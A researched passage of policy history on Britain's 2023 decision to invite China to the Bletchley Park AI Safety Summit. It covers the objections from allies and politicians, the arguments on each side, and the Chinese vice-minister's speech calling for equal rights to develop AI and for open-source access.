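# China's invitation to Bletchley Park and the politics of who attends AI summits

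## How the AI summits work and where China stood before the first one

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence for governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society organisations such as unions, rights groups and charities. Britain hosted the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. South Korea hosted the second with Britain in 2024, France hosted the third with India in 2025, and India hosted the fourth in 2026. Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

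Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and limited it to frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also invited China. Allies and members of the governing Conservative Party objected, and the government left China out of part of the programme, which it kept for "like-minded" countries, a diplomatic term for allies and partners with similar political values.

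On 1 November, the first day of the meeting, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed to a statement on government testing of AI models. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, were to do much of that testing. Several of the institutes have since changed their names.

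Later hosts have invited different guests and put different risks at the top of the agenda. Who attended may have determined which risks governments could agree to name, but that depends partly on how much a host controls.

### What a host decides

The AI summit series has no charter, no members and no secretariat, the permanent office that in many international bodies keeps the records and prepares the next meeting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo informed by a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, contrasted this with climate diplomacy, where a treaty created a secretariat that organises the yearly conference. The AI summits began without such an institution. One may yet grow out of them, but in July 2026 *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still found informal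 governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Even the next venue can be uncertain. Switzerland's turn to host in 2027 became official only at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*).

Most decisions therefore fall to the host government, starting with whom to invite. For the 2023 summit, Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union. It also decided how many people would take part. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, described a "small and focused discussion" of around 100 participants, but about 150 people came.

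The host also chooses the subject. On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the summit, beginning with a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. In the same week the prime minister's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened formal discussions with other countries and with AI companies. There had been some consultation beforehand, but Britain had already settled the topic by the time governments accepted their invitations.

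The host's officials normally write the first draft of a summit's declaration, and the invited governments negotiate it before the summit, often through "sherpas", the personal representatives who prepare such meetings for national leaders. The host also decides who attends each session. At Bletchley Park, ministers from every delegation met on the first day, while a smaller group met at leaders' level on the second and agreed its own statement.

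None of this lets a host compel anyone to come or to sign. A host that badly wants a particular country to sign has to draft with that country in mind, so an invited country can affect the wording before its delegation arrives. This is the most direct way a guest list could shape a declaration, but it is hard to observe from outside because governments seldom publish their drafts.

### Forums with fixed membership

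Hosts of the older forums have less control over who attends. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also has a rotating host that sets priorities and runs the meeting with a small staff, but when Japan hosts, it does not choose whether France attends. The same is true, in principle, of the G20, a group of the largest economies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies with a permanent staff in Paris. At the United Nations, nearly every state has a seat by right.

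By mid-2023, all of these bodies had begun to address AI. China belonged to the broadest of them but to few of the others.

| Forum | Who belongs | China in mid-2023 | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries, with the European Union | Outside | Hiroshima process on generative AI, begun in May 2023 |
| OECD | 38 countries | Outside | AI principles of 2019 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 29 members, mostly developed countries | Outside | Joint projects on responsible AI |
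| Council of Europe | 46 European countries; some others joined the AI talks | Outside | Negotiation of a treaty on AI and human rights |
| G20 | 19 countries and the European Union | Inside | AI principles of 2019, based on the OECD's |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Inside, with a Security Council veto | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021); first Security Council meeting on AI (July 2023) |
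| AI summit series | Whomever the host invites | Not yet decided | None before November 2023 |

Membership in a group does not always guarantee an invitation to its summits. In November 2025 Donald Trump, whose government had stayed away from that year's G20 summit in South Africa, announced that South Africa, a founding member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami, as Fortune (2025) reported. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on the United States to relent, but according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026), South Africa still had no invitation in late October, less than two months before the meeting. The G20 rests on custom, with no treaty to which an excluded member could appeal. It therefore differs from the AI summits in degree: other members protest when a G20 host leaves one out, because they expected that member to attend,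 whereas an AI summit host can leave out a country without breaking any rule.

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post Adan wrote shortly before the Bletchley summit, gave three reasons for governments to prefer small, familiar groups. Fewer parties agree faster, only a handful of countries host the leading AI companies, and rules that begin in a small group often spread, as the European Union's data protection law did. Adan still argued for wider invitations. AI capabilities spread as costs fall, so countries with no leading companies today will matter later, and they may be reluctant to accept a framework they had no part in. The post cited two failed attempts at economic rule-making, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, in which countries left out at the start came to mistrust the result. Exclusion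 also leaves room for rival efforts, and China had just announced an AI study group within BRICS, then a grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

A fixed membership for the AI summits could be narrow. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed two tracks, with criteria such as national AI capability deciding who joined the talks on advanced AI. Their provisional list of 16 members for that track included China but no African or Latin American country. A second track, on AI in the public interest, would have been open to more countries. Rules based on capability might give China a more secure place than relying on a succession of hosts with different views of Beijing.

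The location of a permanent office would also matter. The same memo mentioned the OECD as a possible model but noted that China is not a member.

### The countries outside every group

Many countries were more excluded than China. In September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compared membership of a sample of seven AI initiatives outside the United Nations. These were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe treaty, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of them. Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven.

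The 118 missing countries were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups. They included 48 of the 54 states in the African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia and Pacific group and 25 of 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group. The Eastern European group had one absentee, and the group of Western European and other states had none. Most of the missing countries belong to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Writers define the term differently (Adan included both Turkey and China), so any count of "Global South countries" at a summit should list the countries it includes.

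The figure of 118 also depends on the choice of sample. The advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all of which came from bodies with near-universal membership. It also did not count a country as taking part merely because the European Union or African Union had. The number measures absence from the smaller groups in which richer countries did much of their early work on AI, and the sample seems reasonable for that purpose. A single host can noticeably change the figure through whom it invites. Only six African states appeared anywhere in the sample, and three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

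In mid-2023 the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul did not yet exist. China was party to one of the other five initiatives, the G20 principles.

### China's position, and Britain's

China's government preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many developing countries have a vote in the General Assembly. The UN did not open a dedicated dialogue on AI governance until July 2026, in Geneva. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, while Britain held the council's presidency. According to *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for human control of AI, better testing and the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", and warned of misuse by terrorists. Much of the speech was close to Britain's position,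 but Zhang also accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" and of maliciously obstructing the technological development of others.

The complaint was aimed at US export controls. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. Training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips. The American chipmaker Nvidia responded by designing slower versions for Chinese customers that fell just within the limits. On 17 October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit opened, the department tightened the rules to cover those versions as well. Britain's closest ally was therefore trying to hold back Chinese work on the same systems whose safety China was about to discuss at the summit.

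Britain had already treated Chinese technology as a security risk. In January 2020 the government allowed Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, a limited role in the country's 5G mobile networks. In May the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the company's equipment. In July the government reversed its decision, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and giving them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed. Operators were still removing it when Britain invited China to Bletchley Park. A critic of the invitation could ask why Britain and its allies should share their plans for testing AI with a country whose telecoms equipment Britain considered too risky to use.

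When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023, the European Union and the United States were working on an AI code of conduct through their joint Trade and Technology Council, an important forum to which Britain does not belong. In *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Ludovica Meacci and Pia Hüsch suggested that a summit was one way for the government to avoid looking like a bystander. They estimated that Chinese language models were then two to three years behind American ones, but noted that China had become the first country to regulate generative AI.

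### Risk framing

Governments and other groups can describe the same AI system in very different ways. Suppose a company releases a model that writes software, answers questions about biology and handles office correspondence. One minister might call it a catastrophic danger, because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because its developers might lose control of a more capable successor. A trade union might call it a workplace harm, because employers will use it to monitor or replace clerks. A health minister in a poor country might say its benefits are unfairly shared, because local hospitals cannot afford it and it performs badly in their patients' languages.

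All of these descriptions can be true together. Risk framing is the choice of which ones a text names and which it puts first. This choice matters in practice because each concern suggests a different response. Fear of catastrophe suggests testing by governments and AI companies, concern about jobs suggests labour law, and concern about access suggests providing money, computing power and training.

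The British government chose to focus the Bletchley Park summit on misuse and loss of control. Its public introduction acknowledged misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, but left them to national governments and to international work already under way. It cited the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process as examples of this work. China and most developing countries belonged to none of the four. Whatever the intention, this meant that discrimination and job losses would be discussed mainly in forums that many of the invited governments could not enter. The September announcement was more inclusive and listed the UN and the G20 among the bodies doing important work.

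Britain chose the summit's framing and guest list in the same months, which makes it harder to show that one caused the other. A host worried about biological weapons will naturally invite the countries and companies that build powerful models. If the summit's declaration then focuses on biological weapons, the guests may have had little influence on that. Better evidence would come from cases where a guest changed the host's draft, or where the framing changed while the guests stayed much the same.

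### Invited, attended, signed

News reports often say that a country "took part" in an AI summit, which can mean that the host invited it, that it sent representatives, or that it signed a text. The representatives may be heads of government or junior officials, and they may stay throughout or for a single day. None of the summit declarations is a treaty, so a signature is a political commitment that no court will enforce, but governments still take care over what they sign.

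Every country that attended the Bletchley Park summit agreed to the declaration. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) attributed the plan for testing new models only to "a number of countries" and the companies developing frontier AI. China was invited, attended and signed the declaration, but it was not among the countries that agreed to the testing plan. The UN advisory body's count recorded endorsements, so it would not distinguish a government that attended a summit but declined to sign from one that was never invited.

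## June to October 2023: Britain invites China, and the objections at home and abroad

When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington, there was little sign that China would attend. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting of "key countries", technology companies and researchers, but did not say which countries Britain would invite. It stressed the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" developing an international framework, and said the summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which has China as a member.

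A day later the prime minister's office said only that the summit was for like-minded countries, according to *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023). Two senior Conservatives urged Sunak to invite China. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and said international rules needed "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand Chinese AI better and to seek common standards.

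On 4 July, a member of the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, asked Sunak whether the summit would be open to all nations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency is. LBC's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* (2023) reported his view that an alliance including China and Russia was a long way off. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, a fuller version of the same agency report, quoted him as saying that it was sensible "in the first instance" to talk to like-minded countries, and that the summit would gather people who thought about AI "in a similar way".

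### Objections from Japan, the United States and the European Union

By mid-August, British officials were privately debating whether to invite China. Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* relayed this account from Politico, which cited an anonymous source. Allies were likely to oppose sharing information about AI with China, but Britain wanted a multilateral summit, which was hard to reconcile with leaving China out.

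On 24 August the government announced the date and venue, as Bletchley Park (2023) recorded on its website. The same day, Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023) relayed a report from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, which cited sources in both governments. According to Nikkei, Britain was keen to invite China, but Japan had told London that it would not support this. Japan thought it was too early to bring China into top-level discussions because the G7 had not yet reached its own consensus on AI. Nikkei also mentioned alternatives, including a separate summit for G7 leaders only.

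Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper group, added an interpretation from Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies, who said Japan wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion. A meeting of G7 leaders would have had that effect. But Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and hoped to lead the Hiroshima process, which is enough to explain why it wanted the G7 to finish first. G7 leaders agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, so the objection Nikkei had reported was at least partly out of date by then.

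Politico reported in late August that China was likely to receive an invitation, and that American and EU officials would rather it did not take part. But its September article, *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*, quoted Adrienne Watson, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council, as saying that "the United States is fine with China attending the summit". The article included no equivalent statement from the EU.

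The evidence for the allied objections is uneven. Nikkei's account of Japan's position is the most specific, since it describes a message from one government to another and gives a reason, but its sources were unnamed. For the United States, there is an anonymously sourced report that it preferred China not to attend, and a named official who accepted China's attendance. Both could be accurate, since a government may dislike an ally's decision and still see no point in opposing it publicly. For the EU, there is only an anonymously sourced report of the same preference. All three attended the summit. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed China among the governments at the summit, which one of Japan's vice-ministers attended.

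### The spying case

James Cleverly visited Beijing on 30 August, the first British foreign secretary to do so in five years. He argued that isolating the world's second-largest economy would be a mistake and that Britain needed China's help with problems such as climate change, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

Eleven days later the Sunday Times revealed that police had arrested a British parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. City AM's *Sunak hits out at Chinese interference after parliament ‘spy’ arrested* dated the arrest to 13 March and reported that officers had also arrested a second man. The researcher had links to several senior Conservatives, including Kearns and the security minister, Tom Tugendhat. The news came out hours before Sunak met China's premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in New Delhi.

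According to Hansard (2023), the official record, the Speaker told the Commons on 11 September that both men were on police bail until early October. Sunak said he had told Li that "actions that seek to undermine British democracy are completely unacceptable". In Parallel Parliament's transcript (2023), Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, asked whether Cleverly had known of the arrest before going to Beijing. Sunak did not answer the question but said Cleverly had raised "those issues" there. Two Conservative MPs, Robert Buckland and Matt Warman, asked about international work on AI in the same session. Neither mentioned the possible invitation to China, which the government had still not confirmed.

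In April 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, the researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic who had taught in China, under the Official Secrets Act 1911. Both denied the charges, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations fabricated. On 15 September 2025, a few weeks before the trial was due to start, prosecutors dropped the case (Associated Press, *UK drops charges against 2 men accused of spying for China*, 2025).

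The Act required prosecutors to show that the information was useful to an "enemy". Judges had ruled in another spying case, concerning Russia, that a state posing a current threat to national security could count as one. The government's deputy national security adviser was the main witness on whether China had posed such a threat. Parkinson (2025), the director of public prosecutions, explained in a letter to parliamentary committees that the adviser would not say China had been an active threat between the end of 2021 and February 2023, because successive governments had declined to describe it that way. Without that evidence the prosecution could not succeed.

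A joint committee of MPs and peers found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to stop the prosecution, though it called parts of the process "shambolic" (Wired-Gov, *China spy case*, 2025). The government later acknowledged the committee's finding that the government and the prosecutors had misunderstood what each expected of the other (Wired-Gov, *Government and prosecutors respond to JCNSS report on Cash/Berry spy case*).

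The political argument in September 2023 had also centred on the word "threat". HuffPost UK reported that some Conservative backbenchers wanted Sunak to classify China formally as a threat. He would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge", close to the wording of the government's foreign policy review that year. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that China should stay away from the summit because it was not part of the "free world". "They are a threat," he said, and "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

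### An invitation to part of the summit

On 19 September, nine days after the story of the arrest broke, Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China. He said the British public would not be safe from the risks of AI if Britain excluded one of the leading countries in the technology. Reporters asked the prime minister's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded. *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023) reports that he did not say yes or no. He called China an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and said that Britain engaged with it only when this was in the public's interest. The government had dropped the criterion it had used since June and did not offer a new one by which to judge other countries.

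The same week, Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor of the exchequer, said on the record that the invitation had limits. "We're not going to invite China to every single part of the summit," he told Politico. Hunt expected democracies to regulate AI differently from China because they had different concerns about privacy. But he said China was "not going to go away", and that without some engagement the world might divide into separate regulatory regimes, as it already had for the internet.

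The Guardian reported in September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half of the two-day summit. Global Times later gave the reason as concern about Chinese spying on Western governments. Hunt's remark supports the report that Britain planned a partial invitation, but he did not say which part China would miss. A few days later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation.

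Chinese state media criticised the uncertainty. China Daily (2023) accused Britain of "flip-flopping" over the invitation and of letting domestic pressure and Washington decide its China policy. Global Times quoted Qin An, an expert on counter-terrorism and cyber security, who said the like-minded countries were forming a "small circle" to exclude China. Some of this was predictable rhetoric, but the complaint about inconsistency had substance. Between June and September the government had described a meeting of like-minded countries, then invited China, which it would not call like-minded, then said the invitation did not cover the whole meeting.

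In Parliament on 19 September, an MP asked the technology department what assessment it had made of how inviting China would affect national security. The minister Paul Scully replied four weeks later, in *China* (Scully, 2023). He repeated Cleverly's case for the invitation almost word for word and said that the government had "determined that it is in our national interest", but he did not describe an assessment or say whether the government had made one.

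### Truss's letter and Sunak's speech

On the morning of 26 October, six days before the summit, Dowden said on BBC radio that China had accepted. "We do expect them to come," he added, though ministers would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). China's attendance was still uncertain. The United States had tightened its chip controls on 17 October, and on 30 October *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, suggested that China might be keeping the option to withdraw at the last minute.

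Later that day Liz Truss, Sunak's immediate predecessor, published a letter asking him to reconsider. She was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation. In the extracts quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she argued that the Chinese government's aims differ from those of Western governments because it treats AI as "a means of state control" and a tool of national security. She also argued that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead.

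Sunak gave a speech on AI the same day at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He acknowledged that some people thought he should have excluded China, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve the leading AI powers. He conceded that the decision was perhaps not easy, but called it "the right thing to do". His office said Truss's letter had not changed its position, and Sunak told reporters he could not be completely certain China would come (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, 2023).

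In the speech, Sunak also proposed an international panel of experts to write a report on the state of AI science. The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate its members, so the invitation offered China a possible role beyond the two-day meeting. Chatham House thought that Britain would probably want China in the new research body too, which would set it apart from existing transatlantic and European projects. China's opponents therefore had to consider both its attendance and a continuing role in deciding what counted as an accepted fact about AI risk.

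### The case against inviting China

The fullest argument against the invitation came from Air Street Press, the publication of a London investment firm that backs AI companies. It argued that China regulated AI mainly for political control and had a record of trying to subvert international bodies, and that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves what they wanted to govern. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a post by Garfinkel and Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, recorded shorter objections alongside a case for inviting China. The post drew on a small workshop of experts that GovAI had held soon after the June announcement, without the government's involvement. Several participants favoured inviting China, and one disagreed.

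Truss's claim that China would not keep its word was also one of Air Street Press's main arguments. Its best example was the World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001 after promising to open its markets. Air Street Press considered China still in clear violation of many of those commitments. But China's partners had more to lose in the WTO than at Bletchley Park. In the WTO, they gave China access to their markets in exchange for its promises, so they lost out when it did not keep them. At Bletchley Park, Sunak was seeking an agreed statement on the nature of the risks and a panel of scientists. Britain was not asking anyone to slow down their own AI work in return for a Chinese undertaking, so if China signed a statement and ignored it, the other countries would be in about the same position as before.

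However, if a Chinese signature could do little harm because it committed China to little, it could also do little good. Truss's objection would matter far more in a later negotiation over binding limits on AI, where countries would need some way to check each other's compliance. At the end of the summit, Sunak said that those who opposed inviting China "were wrong", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He based this claim on China having signed, but Truss had predicted that China would not comply, not that it would refuse to sign.

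The critics had a stronger case on legitimacy. Air Street Press pointed to the use of AI in the repression of the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and argued that China took every opportunity to make its domestic model respectable abroad. A Chinese minister speaking about AI safety beside American and European ministers would look like an accepted partner, whatever the text said. Hunt answered that British officials would be "very open" about practices they found unacceptable. That could reduce the benefit to Beijing only if they stated their objections in public or put them in the declaration.

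Air Street Press also feared that China would push the rules in an authoritarian direction, and gave examples from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards. It wrote that China had made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed, and had told others to obstruct working groups until the groups accepted Chinese proposals. Those tactics depend on votes, and the AI summit had none, though Britain's wish for a Chinese signature gave China some influence over the wording. A closer parallel, also from the article, is China's own World Internet Conference, where organisers slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and gave them until eight in the morning to comment. It shows how a host can use its control over the guest list and the draft, which Britain had as host of the AI summit.

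In September, the spying objection was persuasive largely because of the arrests, although the charges that followed never reached trial and were unrelated to the summit. There were also earlier reasons for concern. Chatham House noted that the heads of the British and American domestic security services had jointly warned in 2022 about China's growing technical capabilities, and that Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. A summit attended by the heads of leading AI companies was an obvious target for intelligence gathering.

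Ministers answered that they would discuss some subjects with China but not others. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the London newspaper City AM that the summit was "absolutely not talking about innovations within AI", which Britain would share only with allies. "This is about ensuring the safety of our species," he said in the article, *UK minister*. The distinction is reasonable for many subjects, but it is hard to apply to testing. To find out whether a model can help with a cyber attack, testers have to try to get that help from it, so the results show how capable the model is as well as how safe it is. Limiting the discussion of government testing to a smaller group dealt with this problem better than a general promise to talk only about safety.

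A limited invitation also addressed the concern in the GovAI post that participants would speak less freely about some topics with Chinese representatives in the room. Garfinkel and Heim noted that smaller side meetings would reduce this problem, and the British plan worked in much the same way. The plan's protection was incomplete in practice because, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended closed-door government meetings on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time.

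Garfinkel and Heim recorded two further objections about the summit as a whole. Inviting China might make other governments and organisations less keen to come, and those who came might disagree more. The attendance of Japan, the United States and the EU counts against the first. Air Street Press questioned what participants were supposed to agree on. It argued that preventing catastrophe, setting worldwide standards and widening access to AI were separate tasks, and that experts in democracies did not agree on which should come first. It thought adding "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" before they agreed would be reckless.

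Japan's objection, as Nikkei reported it, was a milder version of this. Limiting China to one day allowed Britain to seek one text from everyone and a more specific one from a smaller group, so that China could not block the second. It did nothing to reduce disagreement on the day China attended, and the text China signed could contain only what China would accept.

### The case for inviting China

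Supporters usually began with China's weight in the industry. Garfinkel and Heim called it the world's third major AI power, and wrote that if it did not adopt responsible safety policies, it could threaten the security of every other state. Ministers said much the same in less alarming language. Meacci and Hüsch had estimated that Chinese models were then some way behind American ones. An opinion article, City AM's *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argued that this gap offered limited reassurance. Developers were learning to use the same chips about 2.5 times as efficiently each year, so a model that once took 1,000 advanced chips to train would need only 64 after three years. On that estimate, export controls could delay a dangerous Chinese model but not prevent one, a conclusion Garfinkel and Heim also reached.

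This is a good argument for dealing with China over AI safety at some point, but it does not show that Britain had to do so at the November 2023 summit. Air Street Press accepted that more international cooperation might be needed but wanted democracies to settle their own position first. Bradford (2023), a scholar of digital regulation writing in September while the guest list was still open, described the choice as one between inviting China and holding a more exclusive meeting for the G7 and other countries that wanted to base digital society on liberal democracy.

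Two further arguments in the GovAI post, both about timing, best support Sunak's decision. Several participants thought that the summit might be the only opportunity to include China in productive discussions. The OECD, the G7 and any meeting the United States initiated would probably exclude it, and the UN might struggle to make progress. "Only" was too strong, since a later summit or direct talks between Washington and Beijing could also include China. But neither had been arranged in the summer of 2023, and Britain could decide whom to invite to its own summit.

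The participants also thought that delay would make China harder to influence. They said its AI policy had a temporary "plasticity" because China was still working out rules for advanced systems. Once it had adopted its own framework and announced its positions, it would have less reason to move towards anyone else's. Like the countries in Adan's argument, China would also be more willing to accept principles it had helped write. As evidence of interest, the post noted that several prominent Chinese academics had signed that year's public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

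Air Street Press replied to this indirectly by quoting Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote that the "first, overriding goal" of Chinese regulation was to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, especially on controlling information. The 2022 rules on synthetic media required "correct political direction", and the newer rules on generative AI required content to reflect socialist values. A foreign summit was not going to change that. However, the GovAI participants were interested in how China would handle extreme risks, which involve the party's need to control information less directly. An official who would not compromise on censorship could still be undecided about how to test whether a model can help make weapons.

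The academics' signatures were weak evidence of the government's position, because professors do not set Chinese policy. A more official statement came on 18 October, when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. According to Chatham House, it called for countries to collaborate on governing AI and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", apparently a reference to American export controls. The initiative can support either side of the timing argument. China wanted to take part in international rule-making, as the workshop's participants had said, but it was already publishing its own principles, so others may have had less time to influence them than the participants hoped.

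Supporters of the invitation disagreed about what China could contribute. Huw Roberts, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in a letter to the Financial Times that China was ahead of Britain and the United States in regulating AI and that its experience would be "invaluable". An opinion article in the South China Morning Post conceded that Truss might well be right that China would not comply, but argued that Britain had still been right to invite it and to try for a consensus on the risks. This position is easier to defend because it does not depend on trusting the Chinese government or admiring its regulations.

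Chatham House also supported the invitation, with caution. Its article cited the government's 2023 foreign policy review, which had left room for constructive relations with China but made cooperation depend on "the choices China makes". It wanted Britain to handle the risks carefully and to persuade doubters at home and among its allies. It also argued, as ministers did not, that China's presence would help Britain show that the summit mattered when several G7 leaders were going to miss it. The article did not say which precautions Britain should take or what China would have to do to keep its place. The government restricted where China could go at the summit but published no conditions that China had to meet in return for the invitation.

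### The invitation and the agenda

Critics of the invitation most often mentioned the use of AI for surveillance and repression. If Britain had planned in June to discuss this at the summit and dropped it after deciding to invite China, that would be good evidence that the invitation affected which risks Britain was willing to name.

The public statements do not show such a change. The June press release, written when the summit was still for like-minded countries, cited experts' warnings that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, but did not mention state surveillance. Sunak's speech in October, after China had accepted, named chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse and loss of control, but not state surveillance. The subject was already absent before China was invited, so the invitation cannot have caused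 the omission, although officials who already suspected that China might attend could have left it out early.

There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. The June release had described a summit on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". By September the government had narrowed this to frontier AI, and ministers then used the narrower subject to justify inviting China. In his answer to Parliament, Scully gave misuse leading to biological or cyber attacks as an example of the risks that required a global approach. Camrose defended talking to China by saying that the summit was only about safety. China's attendance would have been much harder to defend to Conservative MPs if the meeting had covered the wider effects of AI, including its use by police and censors, and Beijing would probably have found such a meeting less attractive.

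## November 2023: what China took part in at Bletchley Park

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, led China's delegation to Bletchley Park, and several Chinese researchers and companies also attended. British and Chinese accounts agree on what Wu did on 1 November, the first day of the summit, but differ on where he was on 2 November, when a smaller group of governments agreed to the testing statement.

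### Wu's speech

The UK government's October programme for the opening plenary listed Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, as the first speaker, followed by "nations at the frontier of AI development". By giving China a place in this session, Britain presented it as one of the leading countries in the field. Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described an appearance of harmony between the two rivals, though her department had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only two weeks earlier. Raimondo used her speech to announce an American AI safety institute, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

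Part of Wu's speech was close to the British position. He called for a testing system based on levels of risk and said AI should always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). He also said China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters.

The rest of the speech was about access to the technology. Wu said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI" and called for cooperation to "make AI technologies available to the public on open source terms". A developer that releases a model openly publishes the trained model so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Wu also wanted the Global South to have more say in how the world governs AI, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), an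 article in the state newspaper China Daily.

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on military affairs, told Henshall that two of these remarks hinted at tension with the United States. He took the claim about equal rights as an allusion to the chip controls. He also said that China benefited from open release, which had long been normal but which some people in the West were moving away from for fear of misuse. The two points are connected, because a Chinese company that cannot buy enough advanced chips to train a leading model can still download one that an American company has trained. Meta had openly released its Llama 2 models that summer. Open release would also help most developing countries, which could not afford to train such models.

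### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Much of the speech came almost word for word from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi had announced on 18 October. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has nearly identical sentences on equal rights, open-source terms, risk-based testing and human control. Beijing had therefore settled its position before Wu left for Britain. It had also circulated the initiative at the United Nations, where its ambassador sent it to the secretary-general in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

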